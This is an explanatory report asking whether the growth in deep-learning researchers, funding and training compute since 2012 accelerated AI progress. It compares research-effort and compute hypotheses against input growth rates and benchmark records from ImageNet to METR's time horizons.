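# Did the surge of people and money into deep learning since 2012 speed up AI progress?

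## What is the surge since 2012, and what could it test?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use it. Before 2012 only a minority of AI researchers took it seriously. Since then the numbers of researchers and papers, the funding and the computing power used have all grown roughly exponentially, and AI systems have become far more capable.

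The surge of people and money did not necessarily cause the progress in AI since 2012. Progress might have come at much the same pace with far fewer people, or it might have depended on faster computers and hardly at all on the people who used them. This question matters most for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. If extra researchers speed up progress, then, other things being equal, AGI is more likely to arrive in a decade with many researchers than in a decade with few.

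### The 2012 turning point

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and her students completed in 2009. From 2010 it had an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. No team entered a deep-learning system in the first two years, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). One team did in 2012 and won. Its network missed the right category on 16.4% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

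The winners were Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. Their network was later called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.3 million images. It ran on graphics chips (GPUs), which manufacturers had designed for 3D graphics but which are also good at doing many multiplications at once.

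Little in AlexNet was new in 2012. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, traces the training method to papers of 1986, and the software that opened NVIDIA's graphics chips to other uses dates from 2007. A Swiss network, DanNet, had already won four image contests in 2011 with the same kind of chip, but on smaller datasets, and computer vision researchers carried on as before. AlexNet was new in combining a deep network, a very large dataset and enough computation. Three people produced it, and Krizhevsky trained it on two NVIDIA cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, spending about a year adjusting and retraining it. The surge came after this result and did not contribute to it.

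Researchers responded quickly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that 24 teams entered in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three contests combined. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks. In 2014, 36 teams entered. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others also founded a conference for the new field in 2013, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which within a few years ranked among the three most influential in machine learning.

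Companies were investing in deep learning at the same time. In March 2013 Google bought the start-up that Hinton and his two students had formed. That year Facebook hired LeCun to head a research centre, and Amazon opened a laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, according to the blog Marginally Interesting (2014). In January 2014 Google paid around 500 million dollars for DeepMind, a London start-up that Facebook had also wanted (USI, *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*, 2014).

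### Compute, algorithms and a unit of effort

Training a neural network means repeating three steps. The network produces an answer for an example, the program compares that answer with the right one, and the program then slightly changes each adjustable number in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each repetition takes many multiplications and additions. The total over all of training is the *training compute*, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly 4.6 million dollars.

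The algorithm is the recipe. It sets out how the layers connect, how the program makes its adjustments, and how it stops the network from merely memorising its examples. A better recipe reaches the same performance with fewer operations. If it needs half the compute, *algorithmic efficiency* has doubled. A system can therefore improve through more compute or a better recipe, and in practice it usually improves through both.

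Researchers contribute mainly by finding better recipes, but finding them also takes compute. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining his network, which used processor time on runs that were never entered in the contest. Money pays for researchers, their trial runs and the final training run, so a sum invested in "AI" could have gone to any of the three.

A forecaster needs to sort these out because nobody has built AGI, so there are no past successes from which to work out a rate. The forecaster does know that people have tried for some time and have not yet succeeded. How discouraging that is depends on how much they have tried, which has to be measured in some unit. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), poses the problem through a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop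 from which most people date the field. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much compute went into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. What probability should they give to its arrival by some later date?

AI research from 1956 to 2020 spans 64 calendar years, and by that measure the 1960s count as much as the 2010s. Measuring effort in researcher-years gives more weight to recent work. If the field grows by 11% a year, about the rate Davidson takes from counts of published papers, half of all the work ever done on AI falls within the most recent six or seven years. The choice of unit also changes the forecast. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with effort measured in calendar years and 15% with effort measured in compute.

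### Three hypotheses about what drives progress

Each unit goes with a view of what moves the field forward, and each view implies something about the years after 2012.

On the **calendar time** view, progress depends on how much time passes, as long as a serious field is at work, and the size of the field makes little difference. One argument for this view is that some work has to happen in sequence, because a result must be published and understood before anyone can build on it. If so, the people and money that came in after 2012 should not have changed the yearly rate of progress, and capability should have risen about as much in 2018 as in 2008.

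If progress depends on **research effort**, which for now means only researcher-years, then a faster inflow of effort should bring faster yearly gains. Most of the confusion is about how much faster.

On the **compute** view, progress follows the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that measuring effort this way assumes growth in training compute is a key driver of progress. Yearly gains should rise only if compute grows faster. Extra researchers count only if they bring extra compute, so if their number soared over a decade while the largest training run grew no faster than before, progress would not speed up.

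These are pure cases, and the truth could well be a mixture of them. Davidson ended up giving each of the three ways of counting a one-third weight. The pure cases are useful because their predictions differ. A speed-up after 2012 would count against the calendar-time hypothesis, and a speed-up without faster growth in compute would count against the compute hypothesis as well.

### Two meanings of "proportionate"

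Suppose that research effort does drive progress. Did progress since 2012 rise in proportion to the effort? People mean two different things by this.

Under the *headcount reading*, each year's gain is proportional to the number of people working, so ten times the people should give ten times the yearly gain. Under the *doubling reading*, each doubling of cumulative researcher-years should give the same gain, so the tenth thousand researcher-years adds much less than the first thousand did.

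A hypothetical field shows how much the two can differ. It starts with 1,000 researcher-years of past work, then has five quiet years followed by five years of surge. An agreed score measures its progress.

| | Quiet five years | Five years of surge |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at work, yearly average | 200 | 2,800 |
| Cumulative researcher-years, start to end | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 16,000 |
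| Doublings of cumulative effort | 1 | 3 |
| Points gained on the score | 5 | 15 |

On the headcount reading, fourteen times as many people should have gained 70 points, but they gained only 15. On the doubling reading, the surge went as expected, since the field gained five points per doubling both before and during it. The calendar-time reading predicts a gain of five points during the surge and leaves the other ten unexplained.

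If cumulative effort had instead grown at the pace of the surge all along, with three doublings every five years, the doubling reading would predict 15 points in each period. Calendar time would predict the same, given the gain in the first period. On the doubling reading, steady exponential growth in effort gives a steady yearly gain, which Davidson notes is a consequence of his own way of counting researcher-years. So constant yearly progress alongside a rapidly growing headcount does not refute the research-effort hypothesis. Separating that hypothesis from calendar time requires a change in the growth rate of effort, however large the surge is.

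Even then the expected speed-up can be modest, because the newcomers add to a large stock of past effort. Suppose a field has 1,000 researcher-years behind it, and its cumulative effort has been growing at 10% a year. Its headcount then climbs from 100 in the first year of a surge to 1,000 in the tenth. Cumulative effort reaches about 5,100 researcher-years, or 2.3 doublings, compared with 1.4 on the old trend. In the tenth year, the field has ten times as many people as in the first but moves only about 2.3 times as fast as it did before the surge. On the headcount reading, it would move ten times as fast. A factor of two is easy to miss if the measure of progress is rough.

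Both readings fit into one equation, which Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects research today. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, the easy ideas have already been found and each new one takes more research.

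If φ is exactly 1, dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δ · L for the technology, so ten times as many researchers produce ten times the growth rate. This is the headcount reading. If φ is below 1, then once the field is well past its starting point, A rises as cumulative effort to the power 1/(1 − φ). This is the doubling reading, because each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same number of doublings of the technology, 1/(1 − φ). That number depends on φ, and is one if φ is 0, two if φ is 0.5, and one half if φ is −1.

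Davidson prefers φ below 1 because of evidence from outside AI. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers in many fields rose exponentially while the technologies they worked on improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ had been 1, those rates would have risen with the number of researchers. This is decent evidence about research in general, though it cannot show what φ is in AI. Even so, when Davidson needs a rough way to weight ancient centuries against modern ones elsewhere in the same report, he suggests that "twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress".

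"Proportionate" also has no definite meaning until we choose a scale for the score. If each point in the table stands for a doubling of efficiency, the quiet years multiplied efficiency by 32 and the surge multiplied it by 32,768, which few people would call disappointing for fourteen times the staff. Davidson counts in percentages, on the assumption that each successive 1% rise in the level of technology has the same chance of leading to AGI. He concedes that this "is not a trivial claim".

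### A natural experiment that nobody designed

An experiment could settle the question by randomly giving some AI fields more researchers and others more compute. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an outside event sharply changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and researchers compare what happened before and after. The surge since 2012 has some of the right features, because it had a clear start and came as a surprise. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) reports that mainstream machine learning largely failed to anticipate it, as did the researchers who built AlexNet. Bao and Li use the break to compare careers in the ten years before 2013 with careers in the ten years after.

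That is a reasonable design for studying careers. Bao and Li followed 5,359 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences before the break and then responded to it in different ways, so they can be compared with one another. The progress of the whole field can't be studied this way, because there is only one field. The shock was also a large piece of AI progress itself, so it did not come from outside the field.

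Google and Facebook hired neural-network researchers because neural networks had just started to outperform other methods. If people and money flow to whatever is already improving fast, rapid progress and a large inflow will appear together even if the newcomers contribute little, so the correlation could overstate the surge's effect. It could also understate the effect if the newcomers arrived after the easiest gains had been made.

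The inputs also arrived together. AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Hinton, on joining Google, said he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". The move gave a leading researcher access to far more compute, so any progress that resulted supports the research-effort hypothesis and the compute hypothesis equally.

Even the headcount is ambiguous, because many of the people who took up deep learning after 2012 were already working in AI. Bao and Li found that researchers with earlier successes were slower to switch, but many still did. A researcher who moves from older statistical methods to neural networks increases the number of deep-learning researchers without changing the number of AI researchers. The inflow after 2012 is therefore steeper if one counts only deep-learning researchers than if one counts everyone in AI, and with the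 steeper count the research-effort hypothesis predicts a larger speed-up over the same period.

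## How fast did researchers, papers, money and compute grow?

The surge can help us distinguish the three hypotheses only if the growth rate of an input changed, so we need growth rates from both before and after 2012. The inputs did not all speed up at once. To make them easier to compare, we give growth as a yearly multiple, where 1.1x means growing 10% a year and 2x means doubling every year.

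### Papers, patents and conferences

Counts of papers and patents go back furthest and grow slowest. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI papers and AI patents both doubled about every ten years over the long run (1.07x a year). After 2012, patents sped up to a doubling every two and a half to three years (about 1.3x a year). Douglas and Verstyuk report no similar speedup for papers. Their data before 2000 has only one point per decade, so it could hardly show a six-year slump like the "AI winter" of 1974 to 1980, when funding fell.

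Davidson's estimate, also based on published papers, is higher, at 11% a year. Over forty years, 7% annual growth multiplies a field's output by about 16, and 11% multiplies it by 65. The estimated rate depends heavily on which papers one counts as AI.

Conference attendance gives a closer view of machine learning. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented AlexNet in 2012 at what is now called NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. According to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025), attendance grew 11% a year from 2010 to 2012, from 1,354 to 1,676, and then 37% a year to reach 8,008 in 2017. Growth sped up gradually, from 19% in 2013 to 29% in 2014 and 49% in 2015. Two years is a short period for estimating the earlier trend, but the increase in the growth rate after 2012 was large.

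NeurIPS submissions grew 18% a year, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Attendance and submissions measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the field's growth halved after 2017. A count of NeurIPS alone also misses work sent to newer conferences, such as the 5,163 papers that Bao and Li counted in the first ten years of the International Conference on Learning Representations.

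### Training compute

Growth in the compute used to train leading systems sped up earlier than growth in the conferences, and by far more. Sevilla and co-authors (2022), quoted by Douglas and Verstyuk, estimated that the training compute of milestone systems doubled every 18 months between 1952 and 2010 (1.6x a year) and every six months between 2010 and 2022 (4x a year). At the earlier rate, compute would have doubled eight times in those last twelve years, growing by a factor of 256. It actually doubled 24 times, growing by a factor of about 17 million.

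Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, which accounts for about three quarters of the growth rate of training compute before 2010 and only a quarter afterwards. The rest had to come from buying more hardware for each training run or running it for longer, so training compute after 2010 is partly a measure of spending.

Compute began growing faster before AlexNet's 2012 result. The estimated break falls in 2010, though that date is approximate because it comes from fitting lines to scattered points.

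Sevilla and co-authors also read the same data another way, treating the very large models that appeared from late 2015 as a separate group. These models started 100 to 1,000 times above the previous trend, and compute within the group then doubled every ten months (2.3x a year). Fitting a single line to all the models since 2010 gives steady growth of 4x a year instead.

Epoch AI's current estimate is a little higher. It finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about five years after GPT-3, so compute grew about 4.4x a year between these two models.

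It is hard to tell how well the trend has held since then. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect existing estimates of AI's inputs and note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. They use a growth rate of 4x to 5x a year since 2010. At 5x a year, the largest training run of October 2026 would have taken nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times as much as the largest run Epoch AI has recorded.

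Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning trial runs and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Training compute grows at the same rate as experiment compute only if that split stays roughly constant, and no long data series exists to check whether it has.

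### Chips and the money that buys them

Analysts measure the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as powerful as NVIDIA's H100 counts as two. The total passed 15 million in data Epoch AI published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

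According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and growth has slowed to about 2.5x a year since 2024. A separate estimate in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues is that the total number of chips is growing 3.3x a year.

These two rates can both be right, because one describes yearly sales and the other the accumulated stock. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of capacity in the first year, then 6, 15 and 37.5. Sales grow 2.5x in each of the last two years, while the total sold goes from 7 to 22 and then to 59.5, growing 3.1x and then 2.7x. After a boom, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for some time.

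The largest AI data centres have grown at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

Spending by the leading laboratories has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on compute in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The laboratories' compute could grow faster than the world's because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI now hold about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years, so the two growth rates have to converge.

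Companies' total capital spending on AI, which covers data centres and the chips inside them, is approaching 1 trillion dollars a year, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together spend more on capital in the third quarter than their businesses brought in as cash. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the hundreds of billions that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important.

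Douglas and Verstyuk compared NVIDIA's revenue with all US investment in computer equipment. The ratio was 1% in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022, so it grew 13% a year before 2010 and only slightly faster, 16% a year, after. But some of NVIDIA's revenue comes from graphics cards for video games rather than AI, and the early percentages are small enough for rounding to affect the growth rates.

### Staff at the frontier laboratories

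Headcount has grown fastest at the few companies that train the largest models, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3x a year between 2022 and 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this with a rate of about 2.4x a year for AI laboratories in general. He adopts a rate of about 2.4x, with a plausible range of 1.9x to 3.2x.

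Two of those sources rest on a small number of public reports. The staff table in Epoch AI's database has 51 records for all companies and years. Companies disclose headcounts only occasionally, and Epoch AI warns that a figure in today's newspaper may be months old. To estimate current numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI, it assumed that their staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

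*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses other data and estimates that staff grew 2x a year at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at DeepMind. These estimates draw partly on market research firms, which often report more employees than the press does and don't publish their methods. With Epoch AI's figures instead, the post gets 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff grew faster than OpenAI's in both sets of figures, but the gap is much wider in Epoch AI's.

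### The rates side by side

| Measure | Before 2012 | Since then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 1.07x | 1.07x | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| AI patents | 1.07x | about 1.3x since 2012 | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| NeurIPS attendance | 1.11x (2010–2012) | 1.37x (2012–2017) | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS submissions | | 1.18x (2020–2025) | NeurIPS |
| Staff, OpenAI | | 1.7x to 2.3x since about 2022 | Ho and Whitfill; *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
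| Staff, Anthropic | | 2.4x to 3x | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Staff, DeepMind | | 1.4x | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| NVIDIA revenue as a share of US computer investment | 1.13x (2001–2010) | 1.16x (2010–2022) | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| Compute spending, OpenAI and Anthropic | | 3x and 4x (to late 2026) | Epoch AI |
| AI chips, new capacity each quarter | | 6x (2023), 2.5x (2024–2026) | Epoch AI |
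| AI chips, total | | 3.3x (2026 estimate) | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training compute, milestone systems | 1.6x (1952–2010) | 4x (2010–2022) | Sevilla and co-authors, in Douglas and Verstyuk |
| Training compute, frontier language models | | 5x since 2020 | Epoch AI |

Over five years, growth of 1.18x a year compounds to a factor of 2.3, 2.3x a year to 64, and 5x a year to 3,125. Someone who asks whether progress kept pace with "the inputs" could mean any of these growth rates.

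The timing differs too. Training compute sped up around 2010 and conference attendance from 2013. The extraordinary year for chips was 2023, and the laboratories' rapid hiring followed ChatGPT. In the longest data series, the growth rate of papers never changed. A speed-up in AI capability "after 2012" would therefore have to be compared with several changes spread over more than a decade.

### What a headcount leaves out

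Staff at the frontier laboratories can more than double every year while the whole field grows slowly, because the laboratories employ only a small part of it. For example, a field might have 100,000 researchers, with 2,000 of them at the laboratories. If the laboratories grow to 2.3 times their size in a year and everyone else grows 15%, the field grows about 17%. If the laboratories hire all 2,600 of their new people from the rest of the field, and nobody replaces them, the field grows just under 15%, because those hires add nobody to it.

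The right count of researchers depends on where the ideas come from. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI often builds on academic research, and that language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. A count of laboratory staff leaves those contributors out. Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so a wider count would lower the growth rate of effort. But they also see a case for counting only laboratory staff, because outside ideas may be of little use to the leading companies when nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

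The payroll figures include people who do no research. Epoch AI's *AI companies* counts all permanent full-time staff at OpenAI but only the main AI division at Google, so support staff appear in OpenAI's figure but not in Google's. Neither figure includes contractors, and companies differ in how much work they contract out.

Hiring is also shifting towards sales. According to Epoch AI, sales and related work rose within about a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Vacancies are only a rough guide to staff, but if Anthropic's whole workforce had shifted as its vacancies did while growing 2.3x that year, the number of people outside sales would have grown 1.9x. That is still very fast, so sales hiring alone doesn't explain the boom. But the 1.9x would include lawyers, accountants and engineers who maintain products.

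Adding up researcher-years treats all researchers as equally skilled, or at least assumes that their average skill stays the same. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He reasonably finds that implausible.

The objection matters less for growth rates than for levels, however. Differences in skill between individuals affect the growth rate only if average skill changes. If headcount grows 2.3x while average skill falls by 10%, effective headcount grows about 2.1x. Douglas and Verstyuk defend the plain headcount on the grounds that since 1970, real wages in the occupations they count have kept a constant premium over wages in general. That premium would probably have shrunk if the average newcomer had become much less able. This is reasonable evidence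 for computing occupations as a whole, but weak evidence about the few thousand people at the laboratories, where a company growing this fast could be lowering its hiring standards or recruiting the best people from everywhere else.

Since 2026, headcounts have also missed the work done by AI systems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, has been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to such agents had grown 100-fold in six months, also about one doubling a month. That share started very low, but if this growth continues, the number of employees will become a poor guide to how much research gets done.

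### Papers as an input and as an output

Counting papers avoids some of these problems, since a published paper is at least evidence that somebody did research. It also gives more weight to productive researchers. Ho and Whitfill use papers as a stand-in for the research that goes into a field, counting those listed under topics such as natural language processing and deep learning in OpenAlex, a database of publications.

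Douglas and Verstyuk treat the same kind of count as an output of researchers and computers, rather than as a measure of effort. Both uses are defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions. If papers measure effort and grow only 7% a year, then little extra effort went into AI, and any rapid gain in capability looks like a high return on it. If papers measure progress, the same 7% looks like a disappointing return on computing power that doubled every two years. To interpret a claim about "returns to AI research", a reader has to check whether it counts papers as effort or as progress.

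Paper counts are also incomplete because, as Ho and Whitfill note, many people at AI companies train models without publishing anything. The amount of human work behind each paper may be changing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If AI researchers have also adopted these tools, paper counts for 2026 could rise even if the number of researchers doesn't.

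### Combining people and compute

Research effort in the wider sense includes the compute that researchers experiment on. To get one growth rate out of several, Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The other three growth rates are for human researchers (L), experiment compute (E) and the compute that runs AI systems as research assistants (K), and each S is that input's share of the budget. Using budget shares as weights assumes that laboratories spend their money well, so that the last dollar on salaries buys as much research as the last dollar on chips. In that case, an input that takes up a third of the budget raises research output by a third of a percent for each percent it grows. If a laboratory hoarded chips for reasons other than research, its budget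 shares would no longer be the right weights.

Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI's compute spending grew 1.3 log points a year and its staff 0.85, and they guess that compute takes about two thirds of the research budget. With those weights, research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 log points a year, which is 3.2x. Cunningham and colleagues get a similar result from a rougher calculation. They assume that people and experiment compute both grow 3x a year, so research effort also grows 3x a year, whatever the weights.

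Davidson's growth rate of 11% a year is 0.10 log points, so the combined measure for one laboratory grows about eleven times as fast as his measure for the whole field. Any estimate of what research effort achieved is progress divided by one of these rates.

The combined rate is also sensitive to the third term, the AI systems that laboratories run for their own research, which neither calculation includes. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on this, and they leave it out because its share of the budget was probably still small. But an input that doubles every month grows by more than 8 log points a year, so even a 5% share would add 0.4 to the total, about half as much as OpenAI's staff growth measured on its own.

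## Did AI systems improve faster per year after 2012?

Some AI systems did improve faster. Programs that recognise photographs and speech improved much faster in the years after 2011 than in the years just before, while chess programs improved at about the same rate as before. Progress in language models then sped up in 2024. Hardly any measure covers both episodes, because scores on the 2012 image benchmark neared their ceiling within five years and the measures in use today start in 2019 or later. An aggregate index such as Douglas and Verstyuk's can cover both, but only by combining very different tasks.

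A new method might cause a single jump in results, followed by improvement at the old rate, or yearly gains might stay higher for years. One good idea from a small team can produce a jump, but the research-effort hypothesis predicts a lasting increase in yearly gains, because people and money kept flowing in at a faster rate.

### Image recognition

The ImageNet contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among a program's five guesses. A version of AlexNet trained only on the contest's own photographs had an error of 16.4%, and a version also trained on other ImageNet photographs had 15.3%. The 16.4% figure is fairer to compare with the other winners' scores.

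| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall, in percentage points | Share of mistakes removed | Photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 15 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 33 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 44 |

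The faster pace continued for at least three years after AlexNet. If AlexNet had been a one-time jump and later winners had gone back to removing 9% of the remaining mistakes each year, the 2015 winner would have missed about 12.6% of the photographs. The actual winner, a much deeper network from Microsoft, missed 3.57%.

The size of the 2012 jump depends on how it is measured. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet represented no more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The winners' scores in the table imply that the 2012 gain equaled about four years of earlier progress by the error rate, five by its logarithm and seven by its inverse, the number of photographs per mistake.

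The weakness of this comparison is that it includes only one yearly gain from before 2012, the one from 2010 to 2011. Some evidence suggests that gain was typical. The 2012 runner-up, which used older methods, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Girshick and colleagues (2014) wrote that results at finding objects in pictures had also plateaued for several years in PASCAL VOC, a similar contest that AI Impacts dates from 2005. Their neural network then beat the previous best result by more than 30%.

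The slowdown in improvement on the ImageNet contest after 2015 is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field. By 2015 the winners made fewer errors than the better of two human annotators, whose error rate AI Impacts puts at 5.1%. Some of the remaining "mistakes" were probably errors in the labels. The contest ended in 2017.

### Speech, Go and chess

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5% by replacing one component of the recogniser with a deep neural network.

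IBM's speech recognisers have a longer record, with reported error rates on telephone conversations of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004, 8% in 2015 and 5.5% in 2017. The error rate fell by about 11% a year in the first period, 6% in the second and 17% in the third. These rates are only rough because the recordings changed over the years, but they suggest that speech recognition progressed well in the late 1990s, slowed down, and then sped up again with neural networks. From 2004 to 2017 the error rate fell by about 7.5% a year, which is slower than before 2004. The later speed-up therefore looks like a clear acceleration if the record starts in 2004, but like a recovery from a bad decade if it starts in 1995. The record stops being informative in 2017, when the best systems matched professional transcribers, who make roughly 5% to 6% errors on the same calls.

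The pace of progress in Go changed later and more abruptly. Go and chess players have Elo ratings, which depend only on who beats whom. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64% against the other, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone needed a head start of four stones to beat a retired professional. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at about 1,930 points, and its own AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in October 2015, at about 3,140. Later versions of AlphaGo reached about 3,740 in March 2016 and 5,185 in October 2017. The step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo looks like a jump, and AlphaGo then gained about 2,000 more points in two years. The later ratings may overstate the gain, since DeepMind rated its programs largely by playing them against one another.

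The best chess programs gained some tens of rating points a year both before and after 2012, according to lists that enthusiasts maintain by running programs against each other. Around 2012, leading programs searched millions of positions a second and judged them by rules that people had written and tuned. Neural networks reached the top of chess only in December 2017, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, adopted one in 2020. Each brought a gain of roughly a few years' normal progress. Rating differences at this level are also compressed, because two near-perfect players mostly draw.

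In these four records, the pace changed in 2011 for speech, 2012 for images, 2015 for Go and 2017 or later for chess. These dates fit a method spreading from field to field better than a general speedup in AI research in 2012. People remember ImageNet and Go because deep learning succeeded so clearly there, so a list of famous benchmarks will overstate how much AI as a whole sped up. The evidence for a lasting change of pace around 2012 is strong for image recognition, good for speech, and weak for AI in general.

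### METR's time horizon

The best programs eventually got nearly everything right on ImageNet, so it could no longer show much progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, delays this problem for today's language models by measuring how hard a task they can do. It expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs, so one scale covers tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours.

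METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours or can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers.

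METR (2026) published a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The horizon has grown exponentially, so its pace is a doubling time:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
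| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Both columns show a speed-up. The first row already includes the recent fast years, so growth before 2023 must have been slower than a doubling every 196 days. (For the three oldest models, METR kept its old estimates in both columns.)

The table also shows how much the measured pace depends on which tasks are in the set. The new tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, to 3.6 minutes, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes. Lower scores for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves did not change. METR thinks the new set is better, but it had no fixed rule for choosing tasks and says the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

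In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Because the correction mainly lowered the horizons of recent models, it made the trend slightly less steep, so the 89-day doubling time METR calculated in January is somewhat too short. Descriptions of the trend now usually give a doubling time of about four months.

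When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If a model solves almost all the tasks, its horizon is longer than the longest of them, but nobody can tell by how much.

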